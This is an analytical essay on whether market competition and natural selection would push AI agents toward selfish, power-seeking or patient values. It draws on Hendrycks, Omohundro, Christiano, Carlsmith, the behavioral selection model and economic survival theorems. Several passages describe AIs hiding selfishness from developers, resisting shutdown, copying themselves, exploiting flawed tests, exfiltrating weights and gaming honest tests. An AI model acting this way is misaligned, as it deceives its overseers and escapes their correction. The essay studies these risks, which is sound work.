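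Cowen is right that the model should include people's choices, but including them does not guarantee a good outcome. The outcome depends on how often buyers want an agent that is ruthless towards others, and how often they can recognise one that is deceiving them. Neither Cowen nor Hendrycks estimates how often either happens. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model of people and AIs evolving together, which supplies much of what Cowen asked for.

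### Why altruism might leave people out

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would lead AIs to help each other but not humans.

- **Direct reciprocity** is helping someone who is likely to return the favour. It pays only if the expected return is worth more than the help costs. Hendrycks thinks an AI far more capable than any human would get little in return from us, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens.
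- **Indirect reciprocity** works through reputation, since those known to be helpful receive more help. AIs might value a good name among other AIs, but he sees no reason for them to earn one with people who have nothing to offer. This assumes that AIs won't judge each other by how they treat the weak, as people sometimes do.
- **Kin selection** favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes.
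- **Group selection** favours groups whose members cooperate. A mixed group of people and AIs would have to beat groups made up only of AIs, and Hendrycks expects the people to slow it down. Selection between groups can also make them more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others.

Kin selection would do little to make AI agents help people. Under its standard formula, Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. Two copies of the same AI model would have an *r* close to 1. A human carries none of the model's weights, so *r* is about zero, and kin selection would not favour an AI that gives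 up even a little to help a human, however much the human gains.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AIs would simply become more moral. He says this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs act on them. Any of these conditions could fail. An AI that concluded it should maximise the total pleasure in the world might replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or deceive humans but not care whether their lives went well. An AI might also know what is right and do something else, as people do.

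These arguments mostly concern AIs that no longer need people. Hendrycks acknowledges that reciprocity makes sense while people can still benefit AIs. At present people buy AI services, make the chips and own the data centres, so an AI that helps them may well spread for that reason. Butler made the same point about machines that need people in order to reproduce. Hendrycks adds a reason to doubt that AIs would stay helpful once they no longer needed people.

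Even if selection works against helping people, the trait would not vanish immediately. Suppose half the agents in a population help people, and helping reduces the number of successors they leave by 2%. If successors copy their parents exactly, the helpful agents would fall to 1% of the population after about 227 generations. That would take many decades at today's pace, but less than a year if AIs redesign each other every day.

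### Why people might fail to select better agents

People could try to breed selfishness out of AIs by refusing to copy agents that show it. Hendrycks expects this to fall short, partly because selfish agents may learn when to hide their selfishness. Volkswagen similarly designed cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished predatory behaviour for thousands of generations without eliminating it. People with such tendencies often restrain themselves when they expect punishment, and they pass the tendencies on to their children.

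In the earlier example of 100 agents, correcting 15% of power-seeking successors would be more than enough to eliminate the trait. But suppose developers can correct only the agents that seek power openly. If hiding the trait doesn't reduce the number of successors an agent leaves, agents that hide it will still leave 1.1 each, compared with 1.0 for agents without the trait. They will gradually take over, even as developers see open power-seeking disappear.

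Boudry and Friederich find this reply close to circular. An agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is correct, but selection never explains where the first variant comes from. In animals it comes from a mutation, and in AI it could come from a flaw in training. It is harder to answer their further point that selection could build up strong selfishness gradually only if agents deceived their developers for many generations, becoming a little more selfish each time without provoking an effective response. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. If one training run produced a fully deceptive agent, the result might be just as bad, but natural selection would not have caused it.

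Competition also limits what developers can do about selfishness they have noticed. If a careful company removes a profitable trait from its agents, a less careful one may keep it and take the customers. If an agent already runs much of a hospital or a power grid, the people who discover the problem may be unable to switch it off without causing serious harm.

Hendrycks sees little point in distinguishing natural selection from artificial selection, in which people choose what to copy. A manager who picks the most competitive agent is nominally in control, but competition in the market largely determines the choice. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection.

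Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His evidence that it produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection in the wild. His evidence that it will act on AI shows only that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, which dogs bred for obedience also meet. For his argument to work, the claim that selection produces selfishness must also hold for selection in this broad sense, and it doesn't.

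This is a serious flaw in the argument as Hendrycks states it. He can repair it by relying on his account of the market instead of the comparison with lions and liver flukes. He would then have to show that companies under pressure choose agents that harm people, as in the example of the $10,000 violation. How often they do so depends more on customers, courts and regulators than on biology.

Boudry and Friederich accept his conclusion for AIs that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats that concession. They also acknowledge that human control of copying does not guarantee safety. An army could control all copying of its AI weapons and still choose the most lethal design each time.

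## Does selection reach what agents ultimately want, or only what they do?

An army that always copies its deadliest AI weapon selects for killing power, regardless of why the weapon fights. One design might want victory for its own sake. Another might want only to count grains of sand, but fight hard because the army scraps designs that don't. If both fight equally well, the army has no reason to copy one more than the other.

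An agent's final values can affect how many successors it leaves only by changing what it does or what others learn about it. If a value changes neither, only luck or retraining can make it more or less common. How far competition can shape what AIs want therefore depends on how often AIs that want different things act differently. There is a well-known reason to think that capable agents with different final values seldom do.

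### Why capable agents may compete identically

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot wins no games while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. It will try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It will also guard its goal against change, as the paperclip agent would.

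Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Besides survival, he lists better technology and more resources, and he concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it has 32, as long as checking doesn't take away anything else it values. Survival has an unusual meaning for software, because an agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if the others carry on with its goal.

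Suppose the paperclip agent and the agent that cares about people each own a steel mill in the same market. The best policy for a mill is to reinvest all profits, maintain the machines and keep thieves out. Both agents follow this policy, one to make more paperclips eventually and the other to build more hospitals. Both mills grow by 5% a year, so each agent still owns half of the total after a century. An agent that neglected its machines would lose market share, whatever it wanted. Competition therefore makes the surviving agents' policies alike without making their values any more similar.

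Instrumental convergence, which people usually cite as a reason to fear powerful AIs, is also a reason to doubt that selection will give them any particular final values, because agents' behaviour depends less on their final values as they get better at planning.

### When agents turn down something useful

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. An agent can also want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

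Thorstad thinks AIs may have scruples too. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give people tumours for use in experiments. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a great deal to gain. But if Thorstad is right, selection has more differences in behaviour to act on, because an agent with scruples may turn down money that a rival would take. His objection to the fear that nearly all capable agents will grab power therefore lends support to the fear that competition will remove the ones that don't.

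Agents with no scruples may also choose differently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that maximises expected utility over a series of choices. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that no suitable definition of power can rank every pair of options.

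For example, a steel mill and a medical school each make possible some things that the other doesn't, so which one gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants. The paperclip agent will buy the mill, and the caring agent may buy the school. If schools grow more slowly than mills, the paperclip agent will outgrow the caring one. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an agent that controlled everything would own both the mill and the school.

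A good planner can avoid this problem even without absolute power. The caring agent can buy a mill now and use the profits to build medical schools later.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, states this reply in a general form. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Money and computers give flexible influence because their owner can decide later what to do with them, unlike a warehouse full of paperclips.

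The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could open with any move, then pretend to be moving second and follow the same strategy. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The real world is much less symmetrical than Hex, and Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments.

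If it held exactly for AI agents, competition would not change the balance of final values. The caring agent would match its rival's every move until nothing was left to compete for. If that agent started with 30% of the resources, it would finish with about 30% and then spend them on people.

Wei Dai, another researcher, replied to Christiano that the phrase covers two claims: that people with well-behaved AIs could gain as much influence as their rivals, and that they would then use it well enough for things to turn out all right. He also thinks that staying under human control can make an AI less competitive, because an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which leaves users unable to copy it.

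Christiano answers that such an AI should act on what its users would want on reflection. They would want it to gain influence for them and leave them in charge of it, so it doesn't have to wait for them to understand every move. But he concedes that the assumption can fail even if researchers learn how to align AI, because many people may hand their resources to an unaligned system when that seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai's second objection also applies only to agents that answer to somebody. An AI that pursues its own values has no users to consult, which could be an advantage.

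### The price of keeping one's values

If an agent that enjoys leisure can plan, it can compete with one that enjoys work. It will see that idling now leaves it less leisure later, so it can work just as hard as its rival, outlast the competition and then rest for as long as it likes. Competition then has no effect on what the two agents value. If the leisure lover idles instead, the hard worker earns more, and competition seems to favour a love of work.

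This plan works only if the agent, and every copy and successor it has made by then, still wants to rest when the time comes. Ensuring this can put the agent at a disadvantage, because it may have to test each new design before trusting it, limit how many copies it makes, or avoid experiences that could change its outlook. A rival that is happy for its successors to have power, whatever those successors want, can skip these precautions.

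For example, suppose two lineages start with equal resources. The careful lineage uses a tenth of its growth to check its successors, so it grows by 4.5% per period and its values never drift. The careless lineage grows by 5%, but in each period 1% of it drifts to some other final value. After 100 periods, the careless lineage holds about 62% of the total resources, but only 37% of that lineage still has its original value. Agents with that value therefore hold 23% of the total, compared with 38% for agents with the careful lineage's value. Competition has spread indifference to value drift, but it has not spread the careless lineage's original value.

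If the careless lineage drifted by only 0.2% per period, its original value would win, with about 51% of the total. Selection may therefore favour a moderate amount of precaution, since agents that take none gradually lose their original value and agents that take too much fall behind their competitors.

These precautions could be easy for AIs. An AI can copy its weights exactly and inspect its copies more closely than any parent can inspect a child. If its goals were stored in a separate component, it could upgrade everything else and leave that component alone, but today's neural networks have no such component. An AI that wanted a more capable successor with the same values would face much the same problem as its own developers. So while AIs are still redesigning themselves, competition probably affects how much they care about keeping their values, and the effect may fade if they learn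 to pass those values on reliably.

### Values that slow their holders down

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has collected other ways in which good values might put an agent at a disadvantage. Small disadvantages can compound over time. Suppose two agents start equal, and one grows by 5% per period while the other grows by only 3% because its scruples rule out some profitable actions. After 100 periods, the scrupulous agent is 19 times its original size, but its rival is more than 131 times its own. The scrupulous agent's share of the total has fallen from half to about 13%. A one-time loss would do far less damage. If the agent lost a fifth of its resources once because of its scruples, and both agents then grew by 5%, its share would stay at about 44%.

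A rule against lying or stealing limits how an agent will pursue its goal, and competition can favor or penalize agents that follow it, whatever their goals are. An honest agent that wants to make paperclips can lose to a dishonest one that wants to build hospitals. Honesty can help an agent compete if it attracts business, as with the customers who would pay 6% more for a law-abiding agent.

An agent without fixed rules may still object to the side effects of a winning strategy. If the cheapest workers were digital minds that suffered, the caring agent would employ fewer of them or pay to make them comfortable. It might accept some suffering for a large enough benefit, but the paperclip agent would give the suffering no weight. Competition here acts on how much weight an agent gives to side effects. Free societies have competed well over the past century, which offers some hope that winning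 strategies need not be cruel, but Carlsmith points out that a century is a small sample.

The caring agent also has something to defend. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and a rival can threaten them. The paperclip agent can put off making paperclips until it has won, so it has nothing comparable to protect before then. This weakness comes from valuing things that already exist and are easy to harm, so an agent devoted to old paintings would have it too.

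Values can also spread by persuasion. If two agents grow at the same rate, the one whose values are simpler to explain, or more flattering to the listener, will win more converts. Competition then favours whatever makes a value easy to adopt, which may have little to do with how its holders use resources.

Reflection takes time. If two equally large agents both grow by 5% per period, but one spends ten periods thinking before it starts, its share settles at about 38%. It could lose much more if whoever arrives first can claim resources permanently. Rashness is usually a fault in reasoning rather than a final value. But an agent that thinks a good future requires careful thought about what is good can't skip the thinking without giving up part of what it wants.

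Strategy stealing works least well against an agent that wants growth and consumption for their own sake, values Carlsmith calls locust-like. A paperclip agent gathers resources to make paperclips, so at some point it has to stop growing and make them. If it turned 2% of its holdings into paperclips each period, its growth would fall from 5% to 2.9%, slightly less than the scrupulous agent's. It can wait, and agents differ in how patient they are, but if a rival never stops growing, there may be no safe time to start.

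Carlsmith imagines a race to settle the universe in which burning a whole galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would be wasting a galaxy's worth of material, while a locust-like agent would have no other use for the galaxy. The paperclip agent and an agent that cares about people would both gain from agreeing to stop burning galaxies, but it is less clear that any agreement could restrain a locust-like agent.

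Carlsmith admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because he can pick the most awkward rival from all possible value systems. Real selection works only on agents that exist, and perhaps nobody will ever build one with locust-like values. Growth rates would also matter less if resources were much easier to defend than to seize, because an agent could then use its share without much risk of losing it to rivals.

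These pressures don't favor an agent that wants paperclips over one that wants to calculate digits of pi, if the two are equally ruthless, patient and indifferent to side effects. Selection can make agents' values more ruthless while what they ultimately want remains arbitrary. An agent that cares about people is at a disadvantage, because caring about people tends to bring several of these handicaps at once.

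### Which motives survive training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the same question to parts of a single AI. Selection acts on cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside a model that influence its actions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets the pattern strengthened in training and leads the company to deploy the model.

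Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram for a coding agent, the agent's actions affect which tests its code passes and how another model rates it, and these results affect its reward. More reward gives the pattern behind those actions more influence in the deployed model, and that influence has long-run effects on the world. To estimate how fit a motive is, they find its aim on the diagram and ask whether an agent pursuing that aim would also increase its own influence.

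Suppose a coding agent wants to write correct code. It does well unless a test contains an error, in which case it scores lower than an agent that wants to pass every test, even the incorrect ones. An agent that also wants a flattering rating scores higher still. When the scoring has flaws, the motive the developers intended isn't the fittest one. An agent that wants reward itself will exploit every flaw, and so will one that seeks high scores only to gain influence and make paperclips later.

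The fitness of a motive can also depend on what the agent is able to do. An AI might want a high number in the log file where the company records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. If it learns to edit the file, the number goes up but its real reward doesn't, so training won't strengthen the motive.

Developers can separate some motives that training treats alike by using what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they make a believable promise of high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency, while one that wants influence will refuse to avoid giving itself away. An AI with a distant goal should also refuse, but it may lose influence in other ways, such as by trying to copy its weights out of the company or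 mistaking a trap for a real chance to escape. Selection can remove such an AI for acting on its goal at the wrong time, but it has much less effect on one that judges the risks well.

Very different motives may still be equally fit, in which case something other than fitness must determine which one an AI has. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, so an AI might be more likely to end up with a long-term goal. But reasoning from a distant goal to the current task takes time, and training may favour AIs that skip that reasoning. Current models also stay fairly close to what they learned from human text, and many finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores. So what a model learned before reinforcement learning may currently influence its motives more than selection among those motives does.

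### Simple agents and planners

A newborn mouse can't work out that it must eat to grow up and have offspring, so it needs hunger to make it eat. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly describes human hunger as a strong concern with food that selection built into our ancestors. In a simple agent, the wants themselves have to produce fit behaviour. A mouse that wanted only to count grains of sand would starve, but a good planner with the same desire would eat because it would realise that it had to stay alive to keep counting.

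Most agents lie somewhere in between. According to the behavioral selection model, the further a goal lies beyond the reward, the better an agent's judgement must be for it to stay fit. An AI that wants paperclips in fifty years has to work out how each task serves that goal and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, while an AI that simply likes passing tests does not. Selection should therefore affect the final values of poor planners more than those of good ones. Competition might shape the values of early AI agents considerably and then lose much of its influence as agents improve, although values that slowed their holders' growth would still be at a disadvantage.

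People plan well, but they still have wants that selection gave their ancestors. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists some that vary from person to person, such as the desire for status, a taste for risk, curiosity and the wish for children. Selection favoured each in some part of the ancestral population, and they now lead people to live very different lives.

Omohundro also distinguishes agents that evolve from agents that redesign themselves by how they lose inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and others can profit from this. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such inconsistencies, but only those that a competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for all its inconsistencies in advance and remove those worth the trouble. Bostrom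 is less sure that agents have a general reason to do this, because an agent that never meets a clever exploiter loses little by being slightly inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent wants, since a traveller who always ranks Chicago first is no easier to exploit than one who always ranks Memphis first.

Selection might still change a planner's final values by turning its means into ends. Suppose an AI seeks reward in training only because it wants paperclips later. The part of its network that would make it stop seeking reward never affects its behaviour during training, so that part may gradually disappear. The AI would then want reward for its own sake, and its network would be simpler. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes the related possibility that an AI comes out of training with goals that are useful in many settings, such as knowledge, power or resources.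 If competition kept rewarding agents that wanted power and resources for their own sake, agents' values could gradually become locust-like without anyone setting out to build such an agent.

Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. A capable AI may need almost no effort to remember why it wants resources, and an AI that foresaw its goals changing would have a reason to resist. According to the follow-up to the behavioral selection model, the model also leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want.

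The follow-up predicts that culture will also matter once agents can stay coherent over long periods and communicate better with each other. Much of what people want comes from culture, and AI motives could likewise change after training. For instance, if all the copies of a model can read from and write to one shared memory, a note that leads its readers to repeat it will spread from copy to copy, whether or not it helps the model.

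## Which preferences survive competition between investors and firms?

Competition can change agents' final values if some values put the agents that hold them at a disadvantage. Economists have tried to work out which preferences do this in a market, though not with AI in mind. They wanted to know whether they could keep assuming that firms maximise profit and investors predict accurately, even though many do not.

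### Do only profit-maximising firms survive?

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that a firm survives because of the profit it actually makes, whatever its managers intended. A manager who finds a good method by luck does as well as one who calculated it. Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) quotes his claim that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to behave like an informed profit maximiser, and will otherwise tend to lose resources until it can survive only with outside money. On this view, economists can treat surviving firms as profit maximisers without examining how those firms make decisions. Economists call this idea the market selection hypothesis.

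We can infer very little about motives from the hypothesis. *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* points out that surviving firms will look like profit maximisers even if they are really pursuing market share or quality. The steel mills run by the paperclip agent and the agent that cares about people would also look like profit maximisers.

Alchian's version leaves firms more freedom than Friedman's. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). For example, an AI running a mill can spend 5% of revenue on free housing for local families and stay in business if its rivals waste 6% on bad planning. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those earning the maximum profit or close to it will last. A firm's room to act on its own values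 therefore depends on how well its best rival is run. Capable AI managers would probably waste less than human ones, which would leave their competitors less room for generosity.

Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, modelled how losing firms disappear when firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices never change and every firm can use the same technology, profit maximisers grow fastest and take over. But Nelson and Winter noticed that the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow. Suppose mills that melt scrap earn more than mills that use ore. As the scrap mills expand, they bid up the price of scrap, and ore may become more profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that once prices respond to firms' growth, the process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

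Firms that maximise profit may not be the most likely to survive. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose owners decide how much profit to keep in the business and how much to pay themselves. Owners who maximise the total expected value of their payouts, discounting later ones, keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm. A firm that keeps more cash than its owners would like has a better chance of lasting. If the same is true of firms run by AI, competition may favour AI managers that keep more cash in the firm than its owners want.

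### Patience, accuracy and attitude to risk

Firms also raise money from investors, so which firms survive depends partly on which investors do. If an investor can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, staking everything on heads at every toss gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after ten tosses is only 0.6%. Staking a fifth of the total each time gives expected long-run growth of about 2% per toss. Staking a twentieth is safer, but growth falls to about 0.9%.

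Betting a fifth of one's wealth maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a policy that gamblers call the Kelly rule. In 1992 Blume and Easley studied markets in which everyone saves the same share of their wealth. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises their result as showing that investors who follow this policy end up with all the wealth. A perfectly rational investor who is more cautious or more daring can lose out to an irrational one who happens to bet more like a Kelly investor. In this setting, competition selects for a particular risk preference.

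Sandroni then let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. He found that if they are equally patient and some of them predict accurately, those who don't are eventually driven from the market, and attitude to risk doesn't affect who survives. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Competition produces such an outcome if markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible future event.

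A short equation shows why attitude to risk drops out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive it for traders who consume part of their wealth in each period. For any two of them,

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = K · (β₂/β₁)^*t* · (Q₂/Q₁).

- u′(c) is how much a trader would value a little more consumption when already consuming c.
- β is the trader's discount factor. A trader with a β of 0.97 values a benefit next period at 97% of the same benefit now.
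- Q is the probability that the trader gave in advance to everything that has happened since the start.
- K is a constant that reflects how much each trader started with, and *t* is the number of periods.

If the first trader is less patient or predicts worse, the right-hand side eventually grows without limit. The total available for consumption has an upper bound in this model, so the left-hand side can grow without limit only if the first trader's consumption shrinks towards zero. The trader's attitude to risk affects how fast consumption falls but not whether it does.

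Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy into one number for each trader, the **survival index**:

log β − Σ P(*x*) · log[P(*x*) / Q(*x*)].

The first part measures patience. It is zero for a trader who doesn't discount the future, and more negative the more impatient the trader is. The second part, the relative entropy, measures how far the trader's probabilities Q are from the true probabilities P. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market will almost surely vanish.

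For example, suppose two traders have correct beliefs, logarithmic utility (so u′(c) = 1/c), and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97. The ratio of the impatient trader's consumption to the other's is multiplied by 0.97/0.99 each period, so it halves about every 34 periods. If they start with equal consumption, the impatient trader has about 11.5% of total consumption after 100 periods.

Patience can make up for false beliefs. Suppose the patient trader believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone bets on one toss per period. The relative entropy is then about 0.0204, almost exactly the difference between the logarithms of the discount factors, 0.99 and 0.97, so neither trader has much of an advantage. The impatient trader would still vanish if the patient one put the chance of heads at 55%, but the patient one would vanish if he put it at 65%.

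### Why beliefs respond faster

In a market with complete trading, wealth shifts between traders in the same way that an ideal reasoner shifts confidence between forecasts. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility are equally rich and equally patient, and one thinks there is an 80% chance of rain while the other thinks 40%. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains will cost 60 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If it does rain, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from half to two thirds. Someone who gave both forecasts equal credence and then saw rain would also have two-thirds confidence in the first. Blume and Easley show that wealth shares in this model always follow Bayes' rule. Traders lose money by forecasting badly but not by wanting paperclips, so the asymmetry between beliefs and values appears in the population as well as in each agent.

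Patience is the exception, but competition selects for it slowly. An impatient trader loses wealth relative to a patient one as time passes, however many trades take place, while a trader with false beliefs tends to lose more with every bet. If the discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97 apply to a year, the impatient trader's relative share halves every 34 years. If equally patient traders bet on one fair coin per day, the relative share of a trader who expects 60% heads halves about every 34 days. AI agents that trade thousands of times a day could therefore take wealth from agents with false beliefs very quickly, but impatient agents would not lose wealth any faster.

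### When traders can't bet on everything

Real markets are incomplete. An AI firm may be wrong about how courts will treat its products in twenty years, but if nobody sells a contract that depends on those rulings, better-informed rivals can't take its money by betting against it. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that missing markets let traders with false beliefs survive, even if they are less patient than traders who know the truth.

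This resembles the problem with training, where different values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or sunny, but traders can bet only on whether it will be sunny. Two traders who agree on the chance of sunshine can disagree widely about the chance of snow and still make the same trades, provided that nothing else they own depends on whether it rains or snows, so market selection cannot favour one over the other.

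Traders with accurate beliefs can even lose to optimists. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders expect too much from an asset and bid up its price. The better-informed traders see that the high price lowers the return on saving, so they sensibly spend more today. The optimists save more and eventually own nearly all the wealth.

*Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) gives an example in which everyone's beliefs are correct. One trader has an income in every period, while the other has logarithmic utility and only initial wealth. With a suitable asset to trade, the second trader's consumption falls to zero with probability one, even if that trader is slightly more patient. In complete markets, only the second trader would have survived. So when markets are incomplete, survival can depend on where a trader's income comes from and on the shape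 of the utility function, and no simple index predicts who survives.

The result about risk also depends on the economy not growing too fast. Suppose two traders are equally patient and have correct beliefs, but the second loses interest in extra consumption faster, with a u′(c) of 1/c² instead of 1/c. The equation then keeps c₂²/c₁ constant. If the economy grows until the first trader consumes 100 times its initial amount, the second consumes only ten times its own. If they began as equals, the second trader's share of their total consumption has fallen from half to about 9%. This trader is much richer than before but has far less influence. In a fast-growing AI economy, values that are easily satisfied could lose influence in the same way.

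### How this applies to firms run by AI

Suppose the paperclip agent and the caring agent invest in complete markets, with the same discount factor and beliefs. The survival index does not depend on what they buy. In the bounded economy of *The Market Organism*, the ratio of their consumption then stays between fixed limits forever, so neither drives the other out, and one can keep spending its share on paperclips and the other on hospitals.

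But the theorems do restrict how much the agents can spend. A trader with logarithmic utility and discount factor β spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period, which is 3% if β is 0.97 and 1% if β is 0.99. A newcomer with a discount factor of 0.999 would spend only 0.1% and would slowly outgrow both. If more and more patient agents keep arriving, the winners will spend a shrinking share of their wealth on the things they ultimately want. In the limit, they would behave like agents with locust-like values.

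Competition selects more strongly against values that raise an agent's costs, such as a wish to pay workers more than it needs to, than against values that only affect how it spends what it earns. If an agent that cares about people spends 1% of its wealth on hospitals, its wealth grows as fast as that of an agent that spends 1% on paperclips, as long as both earn the same return.

However, an agent's patience depends partly on what it wants. An agent that cares about people alive now can't wait a thousand years to help them, while the paperclip agent may not mind when its paperclips exist. Selection for patience would therefore favour the paperclip agent, even if the two were equally good at planning.

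Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, is more hopeful. He expects patient people to gain influence at the expense of those who care mainly about themselves in the near future, and he thinks that values about the distant future tend to be altruistic. This may be true of the people he has in mind, but the theorems imply that a patient fanatic would do just as well, as would an AI whose long-term goal has nothing to do with people. His conclusion therefore depends on which patient agents exist when the competition starts.

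### Hanson on long views

In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson read Blume and Easley's result as a prediction about our descendants. He suggested that if selection shapes them, they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and will not discount future consumption.

Hanson has since argued that competition favours long views in general. *Long Views Are Coming* describes how planning has slowly extended further into the future. Predators plan a short part of a chase, early farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. He expects competition between firms, cities, nations and other groups to continue this trend until the groups that care about the distant future dominate. He would welcome this, because he thinks neglect of the long run is perhaps the world's biggest problem today. But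 he admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people.

Hanson also thinks taking a long view leaves less freedom to do as one likes. In *Long Views Are Competitive* he points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to work or eat, and can betray friends without suffering for it, whereas someone who cares about the next decade has to work and keep their friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last another year but may not last for decades. As with the two steel mills, the longer agents intend to compete, the more alike their behaviour has to be in the meantime.

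If patience is such an advantage, it is puzzling that impatience is still so common. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* Hanson notes that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so an institution that simply kept reinvesting could have bought a growing share of the world. He considers several reasons why none has done so:

- **Genes:** a child carries only half of each parent's genes, so evolution may have taught people to value the next generation's resources at about half their own. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculates that this implies a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year. Robson and Robalino (2025) also find that evolution could have given hunter-gatherers realistic rates of impatience.
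- **Poor planning:** people are bad at making long-term plans. Very large projects usually run late and over budget, and most cost more than they are worth.
- **Untrustworthy managers:** whoever looks after a large store of wealth may steal or waste it. Hanson thinks this is why groups have put so much effort into winning converts, having children and fighting wars, since managers find it harder to steal what these bring in.

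He favours a compromise between these explanations, in which cultures have learned to plan for the long run in a few areas but haven't yet found a general way to do it.

AI could weaken all of these obstacles. An exact copy has all of its original's weights, while a child inherits only half of each parent's genes, and software doesn't grow old. AIs may plan better than people, and an owner may be able to build one that never spends a fund early. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell, writing with Dwarkesh Patel, considers an economy in which machines do all the work and nearly all income comes from capital. Without heavy redistribution, he expects wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest most like Kelly investors and can best commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. Family fortunes now often end when an heir spends them,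 which an AI trustee that couldn't change its instructions would prevent.

### Copying, theft and war

The theorems assume a fixed set of traders who own their wealth securely and exchange it only by agreement. AI agents could break each of these assumptions. For example, they might copy themselves, and the effect would depend on who pays. If an agent has to buy the computers its copies run on, a copy is an investment like any other machine. As long as the copies keep the agent's values, they and the agent act as a single investor, and patience remains an advantage.

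Copying would matter more if each copy were entitled to an equal income or a vote simply for existing. Trammell notes that if governments limited income inequality, the people with the highest birthrates could come to dominate instead of the biggest savers. An AI can multiply far faster than any family, so with these entitlements, agents that wanted as many copies as possible would soon outnumber agents that preferred to save.

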